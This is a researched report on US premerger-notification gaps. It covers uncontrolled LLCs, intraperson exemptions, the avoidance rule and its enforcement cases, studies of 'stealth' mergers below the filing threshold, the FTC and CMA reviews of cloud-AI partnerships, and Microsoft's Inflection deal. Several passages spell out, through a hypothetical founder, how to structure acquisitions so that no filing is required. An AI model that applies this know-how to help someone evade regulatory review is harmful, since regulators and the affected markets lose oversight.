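In *Premerger Notification; Reporting and Waiting Period Requirements* (2004), the FTC proposed to reconcile its differing rules for corporations, partnerships and limited liability companies (LLCs) as far as it could. Since the resulting change in 2005, someone who buys an interest in a partnership or LLC has to file only if the purchase gives them control, meaning a right to at least half of the profits or assets. Below that level, the price doesn't matter. A person can pay $5 billion for 49% of an LLC without filing, whereas buying 49% of a corporation's voting shares at that price would normally be reportable.

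The rationale is that an interest in a partnership is a claim on its profits, and is not a voting security. Only a partner with control is close enough to owning the underlying business for the purchase to count as an acquisition of it. The difficulty is that profits and power often go to different people. The manager of a private-equity fund commonly takes about a fifth of the profits and makes all of the decisions. Under the HSR rules the manager does not control the fund. If no investor is entitled to half of the profits or assets either, nobody controls the fund and it is its own ultimate parent. Two funds with the same manager can then count as two unrelated buyers. (Since 2011 a fund that does file has had to give some information about related funds' holdings, but those holdings do not count toward the threshold.)

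A newly formed buyer that nobody controls can avoid notification even when it buys a whole company. Deals worth between $133.9 million and $535.5 million are reportable only if both sides are large enough. Because a new entity has no regular balance sheet, the FTC's rules count its assets but exclude the cash it will spend on the purchase. The law firm HSF Kramer gives the example of an LLC in which two parties hold 49% each and an unrelated third party holds 2%. Nobody holds half, so the LLC is its own parent, and it is too small to meet the size test because its only money is the purchase price.

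The founder could use this structure to buy the $400 million transformer maker. If the founder and a wealthy friend each took 49% and an unrelated investor took 2%, nobody would have to file. The founder could also run the LLC under its operating agreement, because a right to manage does not count as control for this purpose. Spouses could not split the shares this way, because the rules combine their holdings.

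The purchase money is not counted because, if it were, every new buyer with enough cash for a reportable deal would meet the size test, which is meant to leave out small buyers. But this means a new entity can count as small even if the people behind it are very rich. The gap exists only for deals of $535.5 million or less, so it would not cover the purchase of a large utility, but it would cover many makers of specialised chips or defence components.

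### Moves within one owner's group

Transfers between companies with the same ultimate parent are also exempt, and in 2005 the FTC extended this exemption to groups held through partnerships and LLCs. Merging two companies with the same owner normally removes no competition, because the owner could already set both companies' prices. If the owner's earlier acquisition of control of the second company was reportable, the agencies had their chance to object then.

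That first review may come too early, however, if the buyer plans to apply AI later. Suppose the founder owns a majority of both an AI company and the transformer maker. The founder could later merge them, give the AI company the factory's design data and stop licensing its software to other manufacturers. No filing would be due then. The exemption would not apply if the founder owned only 5% of the AI company, because the two businesses would have different parents.

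### The avoidance rule

The FTC expected people to arrange deals to fit these gaps, so under Rule 801.90 the agencies disregard any transaction or device that the parties use "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply" with the Act. They apply the Act to the substance of the deal instead. HSF Kramer has collected the few main cases.

The earliest group of cases dates from 1988. The threshold was $15 million, so someone quietly buying shares in a large public company often had to file, and tell the company, well before reaching the 5% stake that securities law requires investors to disclose. Some investors asked an investment bank to buy part of the stake. The investor had the right to buy the shares the bank had bought (a call), and the bank had the right to sell them to the investor (a put). On paper there were two buyers, each below the threshold. The government alleged that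 the bank was the investor's agent, so the investor already held all the shares. It sued Wickes Companies, First City Financial and Donald Trump, and all three settled. Trump paid $750,000.

The construction company Beazer used a device much like the founder's LLC. In 1987 it bought $14.8 million of shares, just below the filing threshold, in Koppers, a chemical and construction company. It also formed a partnership with two financial institutions in which no partner held as much as half. The partnership was new and had no balance sheet, so it bought more Koppers shares without filing. Beazer then filed for a public offer to buy Koppers, which closed in June 1988. In January 1989 it bought out the two institutions under put and call arrangements they had negotiated beforehand. The government sued in 1992, alleging that Beazer had formed the partnership to avoid filing, and Beazer paid $760,000.

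In 2016 Toshiba wanted to sell its medical-equipment business to Canon and record the money before its financial year ended on 31 March, which left no time to file for merger clearance and wait for it. Toshiba put the 20 voting shares into a holding company set up for the purpose, for a nominal payment. It sold Canon one non-voting share and options on almost 135 million ordinary shares for $6.1 billion. Canon filed later, got clearance and exercised the options in December.

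The government said Canon had really owned the business since March, because the holding company could neither gain nor lose from how it performed. Canon and Toshiba each paid a $2.5 million penalty in 2019, together less than 0.1% of the purchase price. The agencies had let the purchase proceed, so the offence was closing before the review, whether or not the deal would have harmed competition.

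The Canon case came up again in November 2025, when Novo Nordisk tried to buy Metsera, a developer of obesity drugs. Novo proposed to pay Metsera's shareholders $6 billion immediately, in exchange for stock that could convert into voting shares, and to file for review afterwards. The FTC wrote to both companies' lawyers that the structure resembled Canon's and that buyers can't escape review by splitting a purchase into steps and filing at the end. No court considered the objection, because Metsera went instead to Pfizer, which had an earlier agreement and had already cleared the HSR process.

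Edwards and Genesis MedTech combined two gaps, the threshold and the exclusion of non-voting stock. According to the government's account in the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), Edwards wanted to pay less than $119.5 million for JC Medical, the threshold at the time, because a review would have delayed the deal. Genesis, the seller, valued JC Medical at $125 million to $150 million and refused. In April 2024 JC Medical proposed that Edwards also invest $10 million to $35 million in Genesis to close the difference. According to the complaint, as quoted in *Mondaq's FTC Secures $12 Million In Penalties For Alleged HSR Violation*, the terms for the purchase and the investment arrived in one email, and Edwards later told another company that the price was "below the threshold! Intentional[.]"

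Edwards bought JC Medical for about $2.7 million less than the notification threshold and put $25 million into non-voting shares of Genesis. The government therefore needed to show only that a little over $2.7 million of that investment was really payment for JC Medical.

In July 2026 the parties agreed to a proposed judgment, subject to a court's approval. It penalises the seller as well as the buyer, which is rare, according to Mondaq's *FTC And DOJ Secure $12 Million Settlement For HSR Act Violations*. It also requires Edwards, for five years, to notify the FTC before buying any part of a company that sells or is testing this kind of heart valve in the United States, even when the HSR Act would not require notification.

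In August the private-equity firm KKR agreed to pay $250 million to settle allegations of serial HSR violations, according to Legal 500's *Life Sciences Antitrust Quarterly Update Q3 2026* (2026). That is far more than the $12 million from Edwards and Genesis, but the KKR case was broader, since the government had also accused the firm of altering documents in its filings and omitting others.

### Lawful planning or a device?

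FTC staff and private lawyers disagree about how far the avoidance rule extends beyond cases like these. HSF Kramer quotes a test that FTC staff proposed after the Canon settlement, which is whether the benefit that led the parties to choose a structure comes from avoiding or delaying a filing. If it does, the structure is an avoidance device, even if the parties had a respectable reason for wanting to move quickly, as Toshiba did. A structure that saves tax and only incidentally removes the need to file is acceptable. In 2020 the staff rephrased the test as whether the parties would have chosen the same structure if they had not had to file and wait.

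HSF Kramer would apply the rule only to deals that show signs of subterfuge, such as a buyer acting secretly for someone else, payment in full before filing, or ownership that shifts after clearance. In its view, parties may price a deal just below the threshold, because the buyer still acquires no more than the threshold amount. A buyer may also purchase shares in two stages if it pays for the portion above the threshold only after clearance. The firm also considers the LLC with the 2% investor lawful, even if the parties chose that split to avoid filing, provided they have no plan to buy the investor out. It draws a comparison with tax, where Judge Learned Hand wrote that people may arrange their affairs to pay as little as possible. The firm was defending deals that license a start-up's technology and hire its staff, and companies that make such deals would benefit from its reading.

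In the Edwards case, the Department of Justice wrote that parties must file if they used a device to avoid the requirements *and* the substance of the transaction is reportable. Under a literal reading of the staff's test, a price chosen to stay below the threshold would be such a device, since its only benefit over a slightly higher price may be avoiding a filing. But a company sold for $133 million, with no other payment, is still a $133 million sale after the agencies look through the form, so the second condition isn't met. On this account, Edwards did nothing unlawful merely by wanting a price below the threshold. The alleged violation was paying the rest of the price by another route.

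HSF Kramer's view on prices is therefore well supported, and its view on an LLC whose third investor is real probably is too. Its broader claim, that a deal with genuine economic consequences should generally be safe, fits the cases less well. Genesis issued real shares for its $25 million, and Canon's options were valuable. The government objected anyway, because the steps together amounted to a purchase that the parties should have reported. Every case that reached court settled, so no judge has had to choose between the staff's test and the lawyers' reading of the rule.

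The legality of the founder's LLC would depend on the terms of the small investor's 2% stake. If the investor put in real money and could keep the stake indefinitely, the agencies would have to argue that the purpose of avoiding notification was enough to make the arrangement unlawful. If the founder had privately promised to buy the investor out a year later, the case would look like Beazer's. The agencies would need evidence of that promise, and because nobody had filed, they would have to find out about the purchase before they could request the evidence.

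## How much buying goes unseen below the notification threshold?

Nobody keeps a full list of the companies bought in the United States. The FTC and the DOJ count the deals that parties report to them, and commercial databases gather others from announcements, often without a price. Thomas Wollmann, an economist at Boston University, writes that the full scale of unreported mergers is not yet known. Economists have had more success measuring how companies behave once they no longer have to report their deals.

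### After the threshold rose in 2001

The best evidence comes from February 2001, when the notification threshold rose from $15 million to $50 million. A buyer had to report a $30 million purchase in January of that year but not in March. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) compared deals of this size with larger ones, which buyers still had to report. These yearly averages come from the *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (Wollmann 2018).

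| Yearly average | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Notices of newly exempt deals | 1,732 | 5 |
| Notices of larger deals | 1,240 | 950 |
| Investigations of newly exempt deals | 160 | 12 |
| Investigations of larger deals | 286 | 250 |

The agencies could still investigate the newly exempt deals but almost stopped doing so. They kept investigating about a quarter of the larger ones, so a general loss of interest in mergers can't explain the drop. (The figures for exempt deals are partly an estimate. Wollmann had no FTC count of investigations into unreported deals, so he doubled the DOJ's.)

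The effect on mergers themselves is harder to measure, because companies of all sizes merged less often after the boom of the late 1990s. Wollmann therefore compared mergers within an industry, which he treated as mergers between competitors, with all other mergers. With software companies excluded, the gap between the two widened by 305 deals a year among newly exempt deals and by 64 among larger ones. From the difference, he estimates that the exemption caused 241 extra mergers between competitors a year, or 324 with software included.

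That is twice the number of newly exempt deals the agencies had investigated each year before 2001. Even if they had blocked every deal they investigated, ending those investigations would account for only about half of the extra mergers. The rest must be deals that companies wouldn't propose while they had to report them. Savings on paperwork don't explain this well, because buyers from other industries paid the same filing fee.

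Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepted that the exemption had increased merger activity but pointed out that the data can't separate harmful mergers from harmless ones, since companies might, for example, have been avoiding mistaken enforcement. He also objected to the use of industry codes, which usually cover far more than one market. In 16 of 19 price-fixing cases where the code had seemed a good match, the industry was at least ten times the size of the market affected. Wollmann has acknowledged that courts would define markets much more narrowly.

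His first study also left out most mergers, because their prices were never made public. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann found no published price for about 60% of some 123,000 mergers between 1994 and 2011. After 2001, the number of these mergers grew by nearly 50% relative to those with a published price, which suggests that not all of them were too small to matter. Some law firms had warned clients that an announcement could alert the agencies to a sensitive merger.

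To estimate the missing prices, Wollmann used listed companies' annual accounts, which state the total cash spent on acquisitions. If a company made only one purchase in a year, that total is the price. Most of the prices he recovered were between $10 million and $100 million, so the old rules would have covered most of these deals and the new ones did not. Without such deals, he estimated that $273 billion of annual output changed hands in unreported mergers between competitors from the 2001 change to 2011. Including them raised the estimate to $658 billion.

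The method doesn't work for buyers who publish no accounts. If the founder of an AI lab bought ten companies privately, economists would later have as little information about the purchases as the agencies had at the time.

Small purchases matter most in small markets. Even hundreds of billions of dollars' worth is a small part of the whole economy. An earlier, lower total, $407 billion for 1994 to 2011, was about 2% of one year's revenue in the industries Wollmann studied.

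### Dialysis clinics

People with kidney failure usually need dialysis several times a week, so they go to a clinic near home. A town may have only two clinics, each worth $3 million to $5 million, so a chain that owns one can buy its only local competitor for far less than the notification threshold. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, sets most of the prices, so clinics compete for patients mainly on quality.

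*How to Get Away with Merger* (Wollmann 2020) matched changes in the ownership of clinics between 1996 and 2017 with the FTC's interventions and with patients' health. Wollmann's 2026 summary of the paper counts about 4,000 purchases, around half of which buyers had to report. When a reportable purchase would have left a town with one or two owners, the FTC nearly always made the parties sell the clinic to someone else. It almost never did so when the purchase was exempt, even if the buyer gained a monopoly. Other things being equal, exemption made intervention about 90% less likely.

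Patients did worse after exempt purchases that greatly increased local concentration, which Wollmann defined as a rise of roughly 500 points or more in the HHI, the sum of the squared market shares of all firms in a market. Compared with other purchases, survival fell by 2 percentage points from a base of 86%, and the hospitalisation rate rose by 4 points from 64%. In the earlier version of the paper, he found no such link among reportable purchases, which is consistent with the FTC having stopped the harmful ones.

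He then estimated the effects of requiring buyers to report every purchase. The lives saved would have been worth about $2.1 billion, and the FTC would have spent about $10 million more. He left out the cost to the companies, but including it would not change the result. Two filings for each of 2,000 exempt purchases would have cost $86 million before fees, based on the government's estimate of the cost of completing the older form. The parties would have needed fewer filings, since chains often buy several clinics at once.

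Wollmann expects the benefits of wider notice to far exceed the costs in many other industries. Dialysis suits his argument unusually well, though, because patients can't travel far and new clinics are slow and expensive to open. A maker of grid transformers sells across a much wider area, and buying one small competitor would usually leave customers with other suppliers.

### Prices just below the line

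Wollmann did not test whether companies set prices slightly below the threshold. An unusual cluster would have been hard to recognise because parties like round numbers. He counted 293 deals at exactly $50 million but no more than ten in any of the nearby $100,000 bands he checked. He also thought the ban on avoidance would discourage the practice.

In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart report a cluster of deals by US companies just below the notification threshold from 2001 to 2019. They argue that a preference for round prices doesn't explain it, because the threshold has moved every year since 2005, usually to a figure that isn't round, and the cluster moved with it. They found no cluster just below the following year's threshold, and none among hotel and property deals, which were exempt from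 notification at any price.

The contracts suggest how the parties reach such prices. Buyers in these deals paid smaller premiums over the target's market value, and they more often paid entirely in cash and kept the target's chief executive. They also made more use of earn-outs, later payments that depend on how the business performs. An earn-out gives the parties some discretion over the value they assign to the deal. It can be lawful, but it can also let the buyer pay more than the stated price, much as Edwards Lifesciences allegedly did through its investment in Genesis MedTech.

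Deals just below the threshold were more likely to be between companies in the same industry and state, and in concentrated industries. After some of them, competitors' share prices rose, and in retail, so did the prices of the affected products. *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* similarly found higher returns for both the buyers and their competitors. A gain for competitors is suspicious because a merger that only made the buyer more efficient should hurt them. But investors might also bid up competitors' shares because they expect those companies to be bought next, so the retail price increases are more direct evidence.

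Drug acquisitions show more clearly what a buyer might want to hide. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) followed more than 16,000 drug projects as they passed between owners. Projects were 23.4% less likely to continue if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same kind of illness by the same mechanism. The drop was concentrated where the buyer had most to lose, because it faced few competing drugs and its patent had years left to run. The paper estimates that in 5.3% to 7.4% of acquisitions, or 46 to 63 a year, the buyer shut down the project to protect its own product.

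The paper also considers more innocent explanations. Buyers don't seem to have wanted the scientists, since only 22% of the targets' inventors moved to the buyer. The buyers' later drugs didn't resemble the abandoned ones either. The paper still doesn't conclude that blocking every such deal would leave society better off, because the hope of selling to a large company may encourage people to develop drugs.

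Drug deals in which the buyer's and target's drugs overlapped clustered just below an HSR threshold, while other drug deals did not. The relevant threshold was the higher one, now $535.5 million, because young drug companies usually have too few assets to meet the size-of-person test. Companies eventually launched 1.8% of projects bought for up to 5% less than this threshold, compared with 9.1% of those bought for up to 5% more. Launch rates did not differ significantly around a made-up threshold 25% lower, so a slightly smaller price doesn't seem to explain the gap.

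The same higher threshold can apply to software. A buyer could acquire all of an AI start-up worth $500 million for its code and staff without filing, if the start-up is too small to meet the size-of-person test.

### Unreported purchases by five technology companies

In February 2020 the FTC used its research powers to order Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft to list the unreported acquisitions they made from 2010 to 2019. The FTC's *Non-HSR Reported Acquisitions by Select Technology Platforms, 2010–2019* (2021) lists a total of 819. These included 91 patent purchases and 101 "hiring events", in which a company hired at least a quarter of the non-sales staff of another business or unit within a year. Excluding those, the companies made 616 deals worth at least $1 million each. About two-thirds were worth less than $25 million, and at least 39% of the targets were under five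 years old.

Changing how the rules count the price would have made few more deals reportable. Almost four in five of the 616 deals included deferred or conditional pay for founders and key staff. Adding that pay to the price would have taken nine more deals over the size threshold, and adding the target's debts would have taken three. Wollmann has written that "many" of the companies' deals would have been reportable if the rules had counted these items, but by the FTC's figures, the number is at most 12.

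A lower threshold would have captured more deals, since another 122 were worth at least $25 million but fell below the threshold in force at the time. But 94 deals were above the threshold and still needed no notice, either because one side was too small or because an exemption applied.

The FTC needed compulsory orders to learn what even these five highly visible incumbents had bought. It published only combined figures, to protect confidential information, and drew no conclusions about competition, so readers can't tell how many of the 616 targets might have grown into rivals.

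### Buyers from outside the market

Most of this research concerns companies buying their competitors. Wollmann used mergers between companies in different industries as his comparison group because they are less likely to harm competition, and almost all of the extra mergers he found after 2001 were within industries. Cunningham and her colleagues found no cluster of deals below the threshold among buyers without an overlapping drug. Buyers from outside a market rarely seem to try to avoid notification.

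Outsiders' purchases may be harmless, or outsiders may have little reason to hide them because they expect the agencies to let the deals through anyway. The data fit both explanations. If the agencies began to examine a buyer's AI or its holdings in other industries, outsiders would have a new reason to avoid filing, and the contracts that Kepler and his colleagues studied show how they could do it.

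After its first purchase in an industry, a buyer is also no longer an outsider there. In 2023 the FTC sued over a series of purchases of anaesthesia practices in Texas, alleging that a private-equity firm and the company it backed had combined them and that prices had risen. If the AI founder bought a relay maker and then four of its competitors for $100 million each, the findings on unreported mergers would apply directly, even though the money came from AI. The findings would be of little help if the founder instead bought one maker each of relays, insulators, control software and transformers. None of these studies measures what happens when one owner acquires many companies that don't compete, or whether the source of the owner's wealth matters.

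## What did the FTC learn from its inquiry into AI partnerships?

In January 2024 the FTC ordered five companies to explain the largest investments that cloud providers had made in AI developers. Cloud providers rent out computing power, which developers need in large quantities to train and run their models. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had each invested in Anthropic. The investors did not buy the developers outright, but besides a financial return they obtained benefits such as information and some influence over the developers' decisions.

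### The power to ask questions

The FTC used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it require companies to give written answers about their business, management and relations with other companies, even if it doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law. The FTC can publish what it learns, but it must protect trade secrets and confidential information.

Section 6(b) does not let the FTC block or undo a deal, so the FTC would have to bring a separate case if the companies' answers suggested that an acquisition was illegal. Unlike parties that receive a Second Request, the five companies could go ahead with their deals during the study, and Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic in November 2024.

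The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2024) gave Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI 45 days to reply and required an official at each company to swear to the answers. The companies had to hand over their agreements, including any side letters, explain why they had made the deals, describe their influence over their partners' products, prices and hiring, and list any board seats. The FTC also asked for senior managers' analyses of the effect on competition, documents about exclusivity, and anything the companies had given to other governments. The companies sent in material until September 2024.

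### What the investors received

FTC staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The amounts come from press reports and company announcements.

| Partnership | Investment reported by January 2025 | Developer's reported commitment to the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, before Amazon's last $4 billion investment |
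| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The investments total $24.3 billion, which the FTC described as more than $20 billion. The FTC got the terms largely from confidential documents. The published version blacks out many details and often leaves out company names, so readers may learn that "at least one" partnership had a certain term but not which one.

The investors received equity or a right to profits, and a share of the revenue from the developers' models. Microsoft's profits from OpenAI were reportedly capped at $92 billion. Some of the companies recognised that a cloud provider might eventually buy its partner, although others viewed the idea less favourably.

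The investors also gained some say in how the developers were run. At least one partnership let the investor's executives advise the developer, and at least one gave the investor advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person had earlier served on both companies' boards for more than three years. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model through its own service before offering it on the investor's cloud.

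The developers had promised to spend much of the investment on the investors' cloud services, so that money came back to the investors as revenue. FTC staff called this "circular spending". In effect, a cloud provider was paying for much of its stake with computing power. One provider had said publicly that separate teams negotiated the investment and the cloud contract, but internal documents suggest that several companies saw the two as linked. One provider listed the cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Another wrote that it risked little, because it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if the developer failed.

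Finally, the investors learned a great deal about the developers. One provider saw its partner's customer counts and weekly revenue, and one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. At least one partnership let employees of one company work inside the other. A provider called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball" because it showed what computing infrastructure AI developers would need. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft would have the rights, people and computing power to continue the work alone.

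The developers also benefited, getting money, technical help and access to the cloud providers' business customers, and Microsoft built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI. Some of their discounts on computing power were much larger than those the providers advertised. FTC staff did not study what other large customers had negotiated privately, so they couldn't tell whether the partners' prices were unusual.

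### Three possible harms

Staff listed three "areas to watch" and did not conclude that any of them had reduced competition. They had not questioned competitors or customers, and they wrote that measuring the effect on competition was beyond the study's scope.

One concern was access to computing power and skilled engineers. An investor that profits when its partner succeeds might keep scarce chips from the partner's competitors. Staff had good evidence that chips were scarce. In 2023 one provider wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. Another document included a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were hoarding them. But a shortage would leave small customers without chips even if no cloud provider had invested in a developer, and staff gave no example of a provider withholding capacity to protect its partner.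 Staff wrote that it was an open question whether the partnerships would concentrate engineers in a few companies.

The evidence was stronger that a developer would find it hard to leave its investor's cloud. Spending commitments, exclusivity terms and the technology itself tied the developers to their investors. Amazon and Google offer their own AI chips only through their own clouds, and software written for one kind of chip may not run on another. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving 17 months later. Staff could not tell whether the developers could have obtained the same money and computing power without these commitments.

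Staff also documented the flow of sensitive information, but they could say less about its effects. All three cloud providers develop AI models that may compete with their partners' models, and a provider could use a partner's research methods or sales figures to improve its own models. One company described a risk that investors would "clone" their partners' research. Some of this advantage comes from owning the cloud, because a provider can see which models its customers use even when it has no stake in the developers. Staff suggested comparing what the investors knew with what other cloud providers could find out.

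Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, was less cautious in the agency's announcement. She said the report showed how such partnerships "can create lock-in", deprive start-ups of what they need to develop AI, and reveal sensitive information.

### The commissioners' objections

All five commissioners voted to let staff publish the report, but Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented from its section on possible harms. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) wrote that Congress, state officials and the public deserved to know how the partnerships worked, and that the company documents had added to what was already public. He also thought AI might be the biggest challenge yet to the dominance of the large technology companies. In his view, the FTC therefore had to make sure those companies did not control AI developers to blunt that challenge,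 while avoiding regulation that could stifle AI or drive its development to hostile countries.

Ferguson objected that staff had studied only three partnerships in less than a year and had written that they could not measure the effect on competition. He thought the FTC should not have published "speculation about what the future may hold", and he advised readers to skip the section or treat it with great scepticism. Holyoak (2025) shared these concerns in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, but accepted that the report left "no doubt" that the three cloud providers play a large part in shaping AI markets.

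Holyoak also wanted the FTC to consider whether agreements between cloud providers and AI developers might include terms that restrict free speech, a question staff had not examined. She was concerned that cloud companies had shown a willingness to censor some viewpoints, and that AI could help moderate content in ways users can't see. She did not cite any such term in the three partnerships.

Ferguson's criticism is fair on the claim that investors might deprive their partners' competitors of chips, since staff had evidence only of a motive and a shortage. It is less fair on the costs of switching cloud providers, where staff could point to signed contracts and incompatible software. No commissioner disputed the terms that staff had found, so the disagreement was narrower than the word "dissent" suggests. Ferguson became chair a few days later.

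### Influence that falls short of control

The HSR rules do not treat a developer's dependence on an investor as control. Amazon and Google obtained nonvoting Anthropic shares and notes convertible only into nonvoting shares, so they would normally not have had to file. They therefore did not need the passive-investment exemption, which their consultation rights might have made hard to claim. Microsoft invested in a limited partnership that later became an LLC, so it would have had to file only if its stake gave it control under the rules for such entities. Because filings are confidential, outsiders can't be sure whether anyone filed.

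The UK test is wider. The CMA can review a deal that gives an investor "material influence", meaning the ability to affect a company's commercial policy even without a majority of votes. The two higher levels are de facto control, the ability to determine that policy in practice, and legal control. An investor that moves up a level can trigger a new review.

Influence alone was not enough for the CMA to review a deal in 2024. The target also had to have UK sales of more than £70 million, or the two companies together had to supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. The CMA normally has four months to refer a deal for an in-depth investigation, starting when the deal closes or when the CMA learns the important facts, whichever is later. It examined all three partnerships and found that it could not review any of them, each for a different reason.

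In *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA thought that Amazon's right to consult and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues, and its role as Anthropic's main cloud provider, could in principle contribute to material influence. It did not decide whether they had, because Anthropic's UK sales were too low and the two companies did not reach a 25% share.

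In *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA did assess whether Google had material influence over Anthropic and concluded that it did not. Google had no votes, no right to a board seat and no exclusive contract to supply computing power. It did have consultation rights, but other investors had the same or similar ones. These rights were in a private side letter that Google and Anthropic had first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of them in April 2024, while investigating Amazon's partnership.

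Microsoft's influence over OpenAI was much greater. The CMA started looking into it after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, with less than an hour's notice to Microsoft. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman, and it then offered jobs to any OpenAI employee who wanted to join him. Most of the staff had threatened to leave unless the board brought him back. On 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return and that new directors would replace most of the board.

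According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's staff and executives also put pressure on the board. Microsoft gave its views on the new directors through Altman, and those views were not decisive. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had influenced these events but had not driven them.

It also looked at ordinary business between the companies. OpenAI relied on Microsoft for computing power, and Microsoft had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property. In 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with another company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But OpenAI also acted independently, raising $6.6 billion from Microsoft and other investors in October 2024 and making a deal with Apple. On 21 January 2025,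 four days after the FTC's report came out, Microsoft announced that OpenAI could obtain new computing capacity elsewhere if Microsoft didn't supply it. Microsoft remained the exclusive host of OpenAI's programming interface, which other companies use to access its models.

The CMA decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but could not determine its policy. Microsoft had therefore not gained a higher level of control, and there was no new deal to review. Microsoft accepted that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI since 2019. The CMA had not investigated then because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI wasn't selling anything in the UK. By the time the partnership looked important, the deadline for reviewing the influence Microsoft gained in 2019 had passed. An investor can gain influence while a start-up seems too small to matter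 and keep it after the start-up has become a leader.

Critics suggested that government pressure on regulators to promote growth had affected the decision, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. Although the CMA announced its formal inquiry only a day before deciding, it had been gathering evidence since December 2023, and Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft’s $13 Billion OpenAI Tie-Up Cleared by UK Watchdog* (2025) counted about 14 months of scrutiny. The CMA found that it had no jurisdiction and wrote that this did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns, so "cleared" overstates the result.

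### Changes since the inquiries

The FTC announced no enforcement action with the report, and staff said they had not assessed whether anyone had broken the law. The CMA's three inquiries also ended without remedies. Regulators' attention may still have influenced what the companies did. Staff cited a Reuters report that Microsoft gave up its observer seat at OpenAI to fend off antitrust scrutiny, and the CMA relied partly on changes the two companies had made during its investigation.

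The partnerships are now larger and overlap more. Amazon's $50 billion pledge to OpenAI in 2026, most of it conditional, is more than twice the total investment in the three partnerships that the FTC studied. The pledge weakens the concern that OpenAI would be tied to Microsoft, since OpenAI could raise money from one of Microsoft's main competitors in cloud computing. It also gives Amazon a financial interest in two competing developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. If Amazon gained the kind of access to OpenAI's information that the FTC found in the earlier partnerships, it could learn the plans of both. Google also agreed to buy more Anthropic stock in the November placement.

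### Finding the partnerships to study

FTC staff chose the three partnerships because public reporting showed they were the largest of their kind, citing a Crunchbase article on the biggest AI funding deals of 2023. This was a sensible way to begin a quick study of well-known companies, but it could not uncover unreported arrangements. Even though these partnerships were well known, the CMA did not learn of Google's consultation rights until 18 months after the first side letter.

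Suppose the founder of the AI lab lends $400 million to the transformer maker instead of buying it. In return, the founder gets a share of its revenue, its factory data, advance notice of major decisions and a promise that it will use only the founder's AI. The deal would not require an HSR filing as long as the founder acquired no voting shares or control. The FTC could use Section 6(b) to demand the contract, but staff would first have to know it existed, and a loan to a transformer maker would be unlikely to appear in a ranking of AI deals.

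## Why did Microsoft's deal with Inflection escape US notification, and what did other regulators do?

In March 2024 Microsoft hired nearly everyone at Inflection AI, a start-up that made the chatbot Pi, and licensed the start-up's technology. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million but bought no part of the company and did not notify the US agencies. Lawyers call this kind of deal an acqui-hire. Authorities in the UK, the EU and Germany later examined the deal, and all concluded that Microsoft had in substance taken over a business.

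### What Microsoft got and what it left

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022. The company trained its own AI models and in May 2023 released Pi, a free chatbot that it promoted for its emotional intelligence. Less than a year before the deal, Inflection raised about $1.3 billion at a valuation of $4 billion, according to *Reverse Acquihires and Section 7's Predictive Framework* (2026), published by NAAG, the association of state attorneys general. Microsoft had taken part in Inflection's funding rounds and given it a line of credit.

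On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that Suleyman would become chief executive of Microsoft AI and Simonyan its chief scientist. It offered jobs to all of Inflection's staff, and the vast majority accepted. The fullest public account of the terms is the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), which describes four agreements that accompanied the job offers. Microsoft got a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property. In return for a separate payment, Inflection and its shareholders gave up any claims against Microsoft for hiring the staff. Microsoft also enlarged Inflection's line of credit and loosened its conditions. Finally, Microsoft agreed that the staff it had just hired would give Inflection engineering help for a transition period.

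Bloomberg Law's *US Probes Microsoft's Deal With AI Firm Inflection, WSJ Says* (2024) describes the $650 million as the price of the licence. Microsoft may have given more than that in total, because the CMA counted the credit line as part of what Microsoft gave, though it redacted every amount. The CMA also redacted most of its account of Inflection's investors, so it is unclear how much they recovered. The licence fee was half of what Inflection had raised in the previous year's round, so investors could have recovered all their money only if Inflection returned unspent cash or found money elsewhere.

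Inflection survived as a legally independent company. It kept Pi and its intellectual property, appointed Sean White as chief executive on the day of the announcement, and turned to selling AI models to businesses. In August 2024 it capped free users' messages on Pi to ease the strain on its chips and let those users export their data.

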